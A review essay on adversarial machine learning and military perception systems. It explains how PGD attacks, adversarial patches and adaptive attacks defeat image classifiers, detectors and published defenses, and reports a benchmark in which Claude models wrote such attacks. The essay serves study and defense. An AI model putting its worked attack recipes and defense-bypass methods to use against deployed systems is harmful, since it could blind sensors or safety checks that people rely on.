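# Attack and defense in adversarial machine learning, and whether military perception can be made robust

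## How adversarial examples work and what they could do to military sensors

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how machine-learning systems learn from data, and of defenses against those attacks. Much of the work concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed so that a model gets them wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the earliest instances to 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. Research grew rapidly after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to compute such inputs for neural networks, the models behind most modern image recognition.

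Armed forces want perception systems (sensors plus models that detect, identify or track objects) to go through more video and radar imagery than people can watch. Many of the intended uses are contested tasks, in which an opponent can and wants to influence what the AI system receives. Alhajjar (2022), writing from the US military academy at West Point, notes in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that AI and robots appeal most in enemy-held or disputed areas, because those are the riskiest places to send soldiers. The opponent also has the most control over the surroundings there. Alhajjar's examples of possible errors include a weapon that mistakes friendly vehicles for enemy ones and a system that mistakes an enemy jet for a bird.

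In the literature on adversarial machine learning, the "attacker" is whoever deceives the model, and the "defender" is whoever runs it. In war, this often reverses the ordinary meanings of the words. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study for the American research institute RAND, examines attacks that hide objects from military AI. In its scenario, a side called Blue searches for a valuable enemy asset, and a side called Red tries to keep Blue from finding it. Red is the attacker, even though Red is the side that might be bombed, and a defense succeeds if Blue finds its target.

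### How a small change becomes a wrong answer

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers and returns one label for the whole picture. A common format is 224 by 224 pixels with three color values each, which makes 150,528 numbers. The network uses these to compute a score for every possible class, turns the scores into probabilities and returns the class with the highest one. An object detector proposes many boxes within the picture, gives each box a class and a confidence score, and keeps the boxes that score above a threshold. Finding vehicles in drone video is a detection task. NIST rates detectors as harder to attack than classifiers because the attacker has to spoil the result in many boxes of different sizes at once.

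Training adjusts the network's weights, written θ, so as to make a quantity called the loss small. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If that probability is 99%, the loss is about 0.01; if it is 1%, the loss is about 4.6. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the picture instead, in whatever direction makes the loss grow. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's problem this way:

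maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) over every change δ in the allowed set S

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, and δ a list of changes, one for each number in the picture. In the most common version, S contains every δ that changes no number by more than ε. This limit is partly a convenient stand-in for "a person would not notice", and Mądry and colleagues left better measures of visual similarity to future research.

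*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a simple arithmetic explanation for why such a small change can matter. If a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, an attacker can move every input by ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. Each move raises the score, so with n inputs and weights of average size m, the total increase is ε × m × n.

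With the 150,528 inputs, weights of size 0.01, and an ε of 4/255 (four brightness steps out of 255), the score shifts by 4/255 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 23.6, although no single pixel visibly changes. If the score is the log-odds between two classes, as in logistic regression, that shift multiplies the odds by about 18 billion. If each input instead moves by 4/255 in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.06, nearly 400 times smaller.

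A model's tolerance of ordinary noise is poor evidence that it can withstand an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with random noise added, and those networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial digits, compared with 89% for a network trained without the noise.

Real networks are not linear, and the linear account is probably incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tests the account's central assumption, that a network behaves linearly in the region around a given picture. The test found more bends along the attack direction than along a random one, the opposite of what the assumption implies. The account's point about dimensions still holds. A picture has a great many inputs, and small pushes on all of them can add up.

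### Projected gradient descent

For a real network the attacker gets the direction from the gradient, the list of numbers giving how fast the loss rises as each input rises. Goodfellow and colleagues took one step of full size ε along the signs of the gradient, a method known as the fast gradient sign method. But the slope at the starting point is a bad guide to the terrain further out. Projected gradient descent (PGD), now the standard attack, takes many short steps and recomputes the slope each time. In the version that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, set out, it runs as follows:

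1. Start at a random point within the allowed range around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every input.
3. Move each input by a small step α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Clip any input that has left the allowed range back to the edge of that range.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds, which may be a thousand.

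As a formula, with Π for the clipping:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Consider one pixel value of 120, with a limit of 4 and a step of 1. It may end up anywhere from 116 to 124. Say the random start puts it at 122 and its gradient is positive. The first step takes it to 123 and the second to 124. The third would take it to 125, and the clipping returns it to 124. Meanwhile the other 150,527 values have moved as well, so the gradient for this pixel may have changed sign, in which case the next step takes it down to 123. (The name is a little confusing, since the attack climbs the loss. It descends only if one puts a minus sign in front.)

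This version is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label will do. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label.

*Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026) shows in a small experiment how much more damage the extra steps can do. The digit classifier it tested got 98.63% of unaltered inputs right, a measure called clean accuracy. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a limit of 0.15, the one-step attack cut accuracy to 60.20%, and twenty PGD steps of 0.01 cut it to 32.47%. Both figures are robust accuracies, the share of inputs that a model still gets right under a specified attack. At a limit of 0.02, the two attacks hardly differed and neither did much harm. Changes of 0.15 would be easy to see in a photograph, but digits stay readable because they are almost pure black and white.

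A robust accuracy figure means little without knowing which attack was used to measure it. PGD finds a local maximum of the loss, which may not be the highest. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several pictures and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, so they conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would do little better. This is somewhat reassuring, but a failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, because a better attack might succeed.

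### What the attacker knows

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. PGD is a white-box attack, meaning one made with full knowledge of the model, because computing the gradient requires the model's weights. A black-box attack is made without access to the model's internal workings. NIST adds a gray-box category for everything in between, and Zhang and colleagues expect a wartime enemy to fall somewhere in that range.

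A black-box attacker can work in two ways. The first is to send the model many pictures and build the attack from its answers, which typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. An army does not let its enemy query its models, so the second way matters more in war. The attacker trains a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it and uses the result against the real target. If this works, the attack is said to transfer.

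Zhang and colleagues measured how much knowledge helps an attacker. They used the one-step method to attack a simple network that classified small color photographs with 73% accuracy when the images were unaltered.

| What the attacker has | Accuracy left to the target model |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
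| Network design only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

An attacker who knew nothing about the target did only ten percentage points worse. The target was a weak network with no defense, and Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary from case to case. The numbers therefore can't be assumed to hold for a fielded system, but they do suggest that secrecy alone offers little protection.

The attacker may also know about the defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defender has completely specified the defense, using knowledge of how it works. In the digit experiment, Hummel and colleagues tried a simple defense, reducing each picture to 16 brightness levels, and accuracy under PGD rose from 32.47% to 46.56%. But they had computed the adversarial pictures against the undefended model. An attacker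 who knew about the 16 levels would compute new ones, and the gain might shrink or vanish. Hummel and colleagues present the defense only as an illustration. Other researchers have been less careful, and Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count over thirty published defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

### From pixels to objects

Everything so far assumes that the attacker can edit the picture. Someone hiding a truck cannot, and has to change the truck or the ground around it.

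Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, took the first big step in this direction by designing an attack without trying to hide it. An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern, confined to one area, that makes a model fail. A classifier labeled their photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a printed patch on the table, it chose "toaster" with 99% confidence. The patch also worked far better than a picture of a real toaster. They had optimized it over many photographs, positions, sizes and rotations, so an attacker did not need to know the scene in advance. On a commercial phone app that they had not trained against, the patch worked only when it filled a large part of the image.

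Brown and colleagues thought that their patch exploited the fact that a classifier must give each image a single label. They expected a detector to report a toaster where the sticker was and still detect everything else. Later researchers built patches specifically to fool detectors, and those patches are the relevant ones for hiding a vehicle.

The technique behind robust patches is expectation over transformation, which comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Ordinary adversarial pictures tend to stop working once the camera moves or the light changes. The remedy is to optimize one pattern for its average success over many viewing conditions:

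maximize, over x′, the average over t of [ log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Each t is a viewing condition, a random combination of angle, distance, lighting and camera noise. The first term rewards the pattern x′ for producing the target label under that condition. The second penalizes it for looking different from the original x, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Averaging over every condition is impossible, so at each step the attacker draws a random batch of them (40 views for three-dimensional objects). The attacker then averages the gradients across the batch and adjusts the pattern.

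Athalye and colleagues printed a toy turtle with an adversarial pattern on its shell and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 photographs, some other wrong object in 16, and a turtle in 2. It also labeled a baseball as an espresso, as the baseball's pattern was designed to make it do, in 59 of 100 photographs.

The wider the range of viewing conditions an adversarial change must work under, the larger the change has to be. In simulation, the average color change per pixel was about a hundred times larger for three-dimensional objects than for flat images. This is a problem for anyone hiding from aircraft, because the searching side chooses the altitude, the angle and the camera. In RAND's field trial, patches on a Jeep stopped working once the drone climbed above about 100 feet.

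### The military perception chain

RAND's scenario is a reasonable template for a military perception system. Blue's sensors are ordinary cameras, synthetic aperture radar (which builds an image from radar echoes collected along a flight path) and equipment that intercepts radio signals. AI models process each stream, and a sensor fusion stage combines the results into one judgment about whether the target is there. People then review the positive detections.

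The closest thing in service is the Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting and intelligence platform, built by the software company Palantir. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US Central Command used it to draw on 179 data sources in 2024. It also describes computer-vision models that label potential targets in live satellite or drone video, and people who check the labels. The human role can be brief, since Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, understood from company representatives in May 2026 that parts of the process can run automatically until a person approves a target, after which the software connects the sensor to the weapon.

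An opponent can interfere at several places along this chain. The scene itself is the most accessible, and an opponent can change it with paint, patches, radar reflectors or altered radio transmissions. A better-equipped opponent can beam false returns into the radar receiver. Zhang and colleagues point out that false returns could deceive human analysts as well as the AI, so an opponent would have little reason to use a signal that deceives only the AI. NIST also covers poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data before the sensor is in use.

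An intruder in the computer network that carries the images could edit pixels directly, which would make the laboratory's invisible changes practical. Few intruders would probably bother, because, as Zhang and colleagues observe, an opponent with that access could launch more destructive attacks. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) likewise finds that, given access, conventional hacking is often a more practical way to attack the AI part of a system than mathematical methods. This is why the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, treats strong cyber defense as the first line of protection. When an opponent lacks that access, the threat comes from physical attacks, and the small-ε attacks above mainly serve to measure how fragile a model is.

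### Hiding and decoys

An opponent wants to cause one of two errors: a false negative, which hides a real target, or a false positive, which makes a decoy register as one. Against an object detector, hiding a target means pushing the confidence of the correct box below the detection threshold, while a decoy works by pushing the confidence of some other box above it. The defender cannot fix both errors by moving the threshold, because lowering it catches more hidden vehicles but also lets in more decoys.

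In RAND's scenario, people review only positive detections. They have a chance to recognize a decoy, which takes time, but they never see a vehicle the model missed. Enough decoys will swamp the reviewers, and Blue may end up ignoring the AI altogether. Zhang and colleagues concluded that adversarial attacks pose less risk to US military AI than academic research implies, but they studied only hiding and left decoys for later work.

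Neither error requires an optimized pattern. In a study described by NIST, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred their images without computing any gradients.

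## Published defenses and the adaptive attacks that broke them

Four studies published between 2017 and 2022 used adaptive attacks to test 41 defenses, nearly all of them for image classifiers. Only two defenses proved as robust as their inventors had reported. Both used adversarial training, in which a model is trained on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Many of the other 39 added no robustness.

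### Attacking the detector and the classifier together

Early attempts to make networks label adversarial examples correctly mostly failed, so several groups tried to detect such inputs and refuse to classify them, which looked easier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked all ten detectors from the first seven papers on this idea. They had to rebuild seven of the detectors first because the inventors had not released their code, even on request.

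Carlini and Wagner first tested the ten detectors against an attacker who does not know that a detector is present. Even then, six did much worse than reported, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the inventors had. One detector caught 99% of the adversarial examples made with two simple attacks. Against the stronger attack it caught 81%, and it also flagged 28% of ordinary pictures.

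Another detector worked on handwritten digits only because the pixels along the border of a digit image are nearly always exactly zero, and the attack had made some of them slightly positive. This difference between clean and attacked images disappeared on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes.

Carlini and Wagner then attacked with full knowledge of each detector. Some detectors are second networks that give each picture a score D, which is positive if the picture looks adversarial. The attacker has to fool two networks at once, and the trick is to merge them into one. To the ten digit classes Carlini and Wagner added an eleventh, meaning "adversarial", and scored it like this:

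score of class 11 = (D + 1) × (highest of the ten digit scores)

Suppose "7" leads the digits with a score of 8, and D is 0.5. Class 11 gets 12, which beats 8, so the system rejects the picture. If the attacker can push D down to −0.5, class 11 gets only 4 and the system accepts the picture as a 7. An ordinary targeted attack on the merged network, aimed at one of the ten digits, therefore must fool both the classifier and the detector to succeed. Such an attack succeeded every time against a detector that had caught 98% of attacks not designed to evade it. The changes to the pictures were only about 10% larger than those needed against the unprotected classifier.

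Of the ten detectors, five added no robustness against this attacker, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures. The detector that was hardest to defeat ran each picture through the network many times with a random selection of neurons switched off, and rejected pictures whose results varied too much. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from the merged-network attack, so it would have seemed to work if testing had ended there. Carlini and Wagner then looked for changes that fooled many random selections at once, and 98% of those got through. On color photographs the changes had to be about five times larger than without the defense, but they were still invisible.

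Combining detectors doesn't seem to help much either. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He and colleagues attacked several combinations and found that they weren't significantly harder to beat than their individual parts.

### Hidden gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked the defenses in all nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main venues, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defenses relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients. These seven deprived gradient attacks of a usable gradient but did not remove the adversarial examples.

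Simply rounding pixel values can make the gradient useless to an attacker. With the 16 brightness levels that Hummel and colleagues used, each level covers about 16 of the 256 possible values, so raising a pixel from 120 to 121 doesn't change the classifier's input. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to follow.

The attacker's answer is a method called backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs the picture through the real rounding step, but computes the gradient as if that step had left the picture alone. With g for the rounding and f for the classifier:

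gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, taken at the point g(x)

Rounding changes a picture only slightly, so the substitute gradient is close enough to work over many steps. One of the ICLR papers tested five ways of transforming pictures, including rounding and JPEG compression, on ImageNet, a large collection of full-size photographs. The strongest kept over 60% accuracy in the inventors' tests. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got past all five and reduced that figure to 0%.

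Other defenses used randomness to obscure the gradient. One resized and padded each picture by random amounts before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw was unreliable for the next. Expectation over transformation, the technique behind the toy turtle, broke this defense by using random resizings in place of viewing angles, although the defense's inventors had considered an attack over a larger set of random choices computationally impossible. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%, even though an attack counted as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

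A third group of defenses cleaned the picture in a long loop before classifying it. Gradients tend to vanish or explode when computed back through so many steps. The attacker can again skip the loop when computing the gradient, and doing so cut one such defense's accuracy under attack from 46% to 9%.

Six of the seven defenses with obfuscated gradients failed completely. The seventh failed partly, still classifying 55% of handwritten digits correctly. The claims of the other two ICLR defenses, both based on adversarial training, held up.

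Adding a gradient-hiding trick to adversarial training could make a network less robust. One defense replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it reached 80% accuracy under attack in its inventors' tests but 30% in the new ones, well below adversarial training alone. The encoding had weakened the attack used during training, so the network was never trained on strong adversarial examples.

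### A break worked through

These results changed how researchers tested defenses. Almost none of the defense papers before 2017 included an adaptive attack, and by 2020 nearly all did. To find out whether the newer defenses were any better, Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and lowered the accuracy of every one. The developers of twelve confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

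One of the thirteen defenses was an ensemble, which averages the answers of several networks. Its inventors had trained the networks to disagree about the wrong classes, in the hope that no single change would fool them all. They reported a robust accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 against attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about two and a half brightness steps out of 255.

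Tramèr and colleagues noticed an odd result in the original paper. At a limit of 0.02, the ensemble scored 30.4%, against 27.8% for a leading adversarially trained model, which was unlikely for a method with no adversarial training. The inventors had also run PGD for only ten steps, each a tenth of the limit. A pixel that starts at its original value can reach the edge of the allowed range in ten such steps only if every step moves it in the same direction, so the attack had probably stopped too early.

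The break then went as follows:

1. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%.
2. Taking 50 steps cut it to 20%.
3. Taking 250 steps cut it to 10%, and further steps made no difference.
4. Attacking each picture three times cut it to 7%.
5. Switching to a different kind of attack cut it to 5%. This one starts from a heavily distorted picture that the model already gets wrong, and moves back toward the original while keeping the model wrong.
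6. Repeating that attack on the pictures that were left cut accuracy to 0%.

Most of the fall, from 48% to 10%, came from running the standard attack properly. The inventors could have done this, but the attack in step 5 was not yet available when they published.

Another set of networks, which voted using a kind of error-correcting code, got nearly 40% of pictures right at a limit of 0.5. At that limit an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which gives 10% on CIFAR-10. The attack must therefore have been failing, and the cause was a chain of logarithms and exponentials that made the gradient numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the chain, strengthened the attack a little, and cut accuracy at the usual limit from 57% to under 5%.

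In other cases the attack optimized for the wrong goal. One defense used ten adversarially trained detectors, one for each class, and an attacker only had to raise one wrong detector's score above the correct detector's. The inventors' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong detectors, but the correct detector's score can rise just as much, leaving the answer unchanged. An attack that targeted each wrong class in turn did much better.

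The table gives some of the results from 2018 and 2020, all on CIFAR-10 with a limit of about eight brightness steps.

| Defense | Attacked in | Accuracy reported | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels encoded as ones and zeros | 2018 | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Pictures cleaned by a generative model | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| Only the strongest signals kept in each layer, with adversarial training | 2020 | 50% | 0.16% |
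| Networks voting with an error-correcting code | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
| Picture blended with other pictures | 2020 | 57% | 43.9% |
| One adversarially trained detector per class | 2020 | 55% | 37% |

The last two defenses kept a good deal of accuracy, but probably mostly because of adversarial training. The blending defense's underlying model had 42.5% accuracy without blending. The ten detectors did worse than plain adversarial training.

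### Defenses that act on each new picture

By 2022, a newer family of defenses was getting attention. They run a further round of optimization on every picture they receive, either to clean the picture or to adjust the network, which would ordinarily stay fixed after training. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine of these defenses and also measured the same models with the defense switched off. The table shows eight, all tested on CIFAR-10 with attacks limited to eight brightness steps. The ninth kept 5.6% accuracy under attacks limited to two steps.

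| What the defense does | Reported | Re-measured | Model without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a self-stabilizing layer | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Shifts the picture away from every class | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Shifts the picture toward the model's first guess | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Cleans the picture to satisfy a detector | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Cleans the picture by contrast with other images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
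| Cleans the picture in one step, with a helper network | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Cleans the picture until altered copies agree | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Cleans the picture with a denoising model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0% |

The first five were added to models that were already robust. None of the five improved its model, and four made it slightly worse. The denoising model is the best case for the approach, since it raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy under attack from zero to 33.7%. But plain adversarial training does considerably better, and the denoising model took 176 times as much computing time per picture. Across all nine defenses, computing time ranged from 2 to 518 times the normal amount.

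Some of the inflated figures arose because a widely used attack program returns the original picture when it fails to fool a model. Several researchers had tested their defenses by running the program against the undefended model and passing the resulting pictures to the defended one. Because the undefended model was already fairly robust, most of the "adversarial" pictures were unaltered. When Croce and colleagues repeated this procedure for the self-stabilizing layer, they got 60.9%. The figure was 52.2% when they also passed on the altered pictures from failed attempts.

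The defense that shifts a picture toward the model's first prediction could not have worked even in principle, because when that prediction is wrong, the shift only makes the model more confident in it. The shift does disrupt attacks that rely on confidence scores, which explains the high reported figure. An attack that used only the final label worked equally well with and without the defense.

Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same pattern in defenses for language models.

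### Patch defenses for object detectors

All these defenses deal with faint changes spread across a whole picture or, in one case, a sound recording. Patches that might hide a vehicle are a different problem. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested eleven defenses against patches, using pedestrians as the targets. They made 94 patches with 13 attack methods, aimed them at 11 detectors and produced 94,000 test pictures. Most of the eleven defenses are designed to find the patch and blank it out before the detector processes the picture.

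The table covers the nine defenses without a mathematical guarantee. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more people and raises fewer false alarms. The average score without any defense was 30.7. The first two columns of numbers are for patches made without the defense in mind.

| Defense | Average score | Worst score | Against adaptive attacks |
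|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | Weakened |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | Held up fairly well |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | Weakened |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 | Weakened |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.1 | 26.6 | Weakened |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | Easily bypassed |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 | Held up fairly well |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 | Held up fairly well |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 | Held up fairly well |

Patch defenses clearly do some good against an attacker who ignores them, and the best defense more than doubled the average score. Four defenses held up against adaptive attacks, but three of those were the three that had helped least against non-adaptive attacks.

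The fourth, PAD, needs about 30 seconds per picture, which makes it too slow for live video. In tests with printed patches photographed by phone from up to nine meters away, it also tended to mistake people for patches, and many of the other defenses did better.

Of the four defenses that held up, Zheng and colleagues think PAD survived because it uses a large, complex model that is hard to get gradients through, and DIFFender because it is randomized. Both properties also helped make the ICLR defenses look strong in 2018, before anyone attacked them properly, so a better attack might well beat PAD and DIFFender.

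The explanation for Jedi and Zmask is more encouraging. Jedi looks for areas with an unusual amount of detail, and Zmask looks for areas that set off unusually strong signals inside the network. A patch seems to need these properties to work, so an attacker who suppresses them also weakens the patch.

Several defenses learn what a patch looks like from a collection of examples, and an enemy can design a patch that is not in the collection. SAC originally scored only 4.2 against one type of patch, but it scored 71.3 after Zheng and colleagues retrained it on their larger collection, which did not include that type. The same retraining raised Ad-YOLO's score only from 18.3 to 22.4. A broad collection can evidently help a lot against unfamiliar patches, but a defender can't count on it.

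### Automated attacks

All the breaks so far took expert labor. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people must design adaptive attacks by hand for each defense, and that no automated tool would be able to test defenses comprehensively. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure how well language models could do that work. An AI agent gets a defense's code and 1,000 pictures, and must write a program that alters the pictures within a set limit. The attack succeeds if it cuts accuracy to less than half its normal level.

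The benchmark consists of 24 defenses that experts had rewritten as clean teaching exercises and 51 implementations from real research code. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 (75%) of the exercises but only 13% or 17% of the real implementations (the paper gives both figures). The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 of the exercises and 11 (about 21%) of the real implementations.

Many of the attacks failed because of software problems, which are not evidence that the defenses are robust. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defenses to run in the required form, so 20 of its 40 failures came before it had started on the gradient. It obtained a gradient from 22 defenses, then succeeded with a one-step attack on 13 and with PGD on 11. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses that used an old version of a programming library, because they kept calling functions that version did not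 contain.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and coding agents have improved enormously since, so the 21% is probably far below what current models can do. The attacks already cost only about 50 cents per defense with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If agents become reliable at this, defenders will benefit too, because they could run a serious adaptive attack on every defense before relying on it. An enemy would still need the code, or a good guess at how the defense works.

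### How far to trust the record

Attackers have more reason to publish their successes than their failures, so the published record might exaggerate how easily defenses break. This doesn't look like a serious problem within each study. Carlini and Wagner examined the first seven detection papers, the 2018 study covered every ICLR paper that fit its criteria, and Tramèr and colleagues reported on all the defenses they had initially selected.

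The bias could still affect which studies get written. Carlini and colleagues note that the field doesn't usually consider breaking a single defense a research contribution, so published attacks tend to break many at once. A team that tried ten defenses and broke two might not have had enough for a paper. But many breaks of single defenses probably go unreported for the same reason. The group of researchers doing this work is also small. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the first three of the four studies, though a separate team wrote the fourth and reached much the same conclusion.

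The 41 defenses are also a small part of the literature. When Carlini and colleagues searched ten years of papers for their benchmark, they found about 1,650 that seemed to concern defenses against adversarial examples. They narrowed these to 211 clearly distinct defenses with public code, and got the code from 46 papers running. Most published defenses have probably never faced a determined outside attacker.

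The overall failure rate depends on which defenses are counted. Attackers usually test only one or two of the dozens of variants of adversarial training, because the rest would behave alike. If every variant counted separately, the share of defenses that survive would be much higher. The record is strong evidence against claims that a new trick gives high robustness without adversarial training, but much weaker evidence that no defense works.

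Poor testing explains many of the breaks. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new attack techniques, and they say some versions of the ideas they broke might still help. Inventors now test more carefully, but the accuracy they report is still too high, by 5 to 13 percentage points for the five defenses in the 2022 study that were added to robust models. If a buyer has only the inventor's figure, the true one is probably lower, possibly by a lot.

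The main reason these results may not carry over to military use is that most of the attackers had full knowledge of the model and the defense. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner think a defender should assume at least that the attacker knows the network's design and can query it, but an enemy in war would normally have less access than that. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) treats it as an open question whether defenses that fail against a fully informed attacker might still work against a weaker one.

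In one of Carlini and Wagner's detector tests, the attacker knew the method but had to train a substitute model on different data. The attack still succeeded 98% of the time on handwritten digits, but the changes had to be more than twice as large as with full knowledge. Nearly all of that increase came from the attacker's ignorance of the model, and the detector added only 4%.

Tramèr and colleagues likewise note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, which is less alarming than RAND's small experiment on an undefended network suggested. Secrecy therefore seems to provide some protection, and a defense that fails in the laboratory may still make an enemy's work harder. How long that protection lasts depends on how well an army can keep its models out of enemy hands, which is difficult if the models run on drones that get shot down.

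## The defenses that survive attack and how much they protect

Adversarial training is the main practical defense that has kept most of its reported robustness through years of adaptive attacks. Certified defenses carry a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit can break them. Both work much better against faint changes to a picture than against a painted or printed pattern.

### Adversarial training

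Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the average loss small even after an attacker has done the worst possible thing to each picture:

minimize, over θ, the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem and the rest is the defender's, which is why researchers call this a min-max problem. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it with PGD:

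1. Take a batch of pictures, hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each picture.
2. Compute the loss on the altered pictures, using their correct labels.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss.
4. Attack the next batch from scratch, because the new weights have new weak points.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses typical settings of ten PGD steps of 2/255, with a limit of 8/255. With these settings, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The paper also uses TRADES, a popular variant of the loss that balances performance on clean pictures against performance on attacked ones.

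Adversarial training has probably outlasted other defenses because it gives an attacker nothing to bypass. The finished model is an ordinary network with usable gradients and no filter or detector in front of it. Most of the broken defenses only kept PGD from finding adversarial examples, whereas adversarial training uses those examples to adjust the weights so that the network resists them.

Adversarial training protects a model only as well as the attack used in training allows, though. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a study of text classifiers, set a target of under 10% success for a strong gradient-based attack. When the training used a weaker attack based on random tokens, no model of any size met the target.

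Adversarial training also helps models handle random changes to their inputs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 229 models and found that it usually improved accuracy under such changes more than methods designed for them did. An army would get some of this benefit even on tasks with no opponent.

### AutoAttack and the RobustBench ranking

Comparing defenses requires an attack that is hard to run badly by accident. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published one called AutoAttack, which combines four attacks that need no tuning. A picture counts toward a model's score only if the model withstands all four. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and maximize different loss functions. A third looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes to square blocks of the picture and keeps those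 that push the model toward a wrong label. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that hidden gradients are unlikely to inflate a model's AutoAttack score because Square Attack uses no gradients.

RobustBench is a public ranking of models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It also gives the best known robust accuracy, which is lower if someone has found a stronger attack. The table shows how its CIFAR-10 figures have changed at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

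| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| With extra unlabeled pictures, 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| With a larger network, 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| With 50 million synthetic pictures, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| With 300 million synthetic pictures, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

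The last row is Bartoldson and colleagues' model. An attacker with full knowledge of it can make it misclassify about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right. It does far better than an undefended network, but progress has slowed. Robust accuracy rose by 15 points between the 2018 and 2019 models, then by 14 over the next five years.

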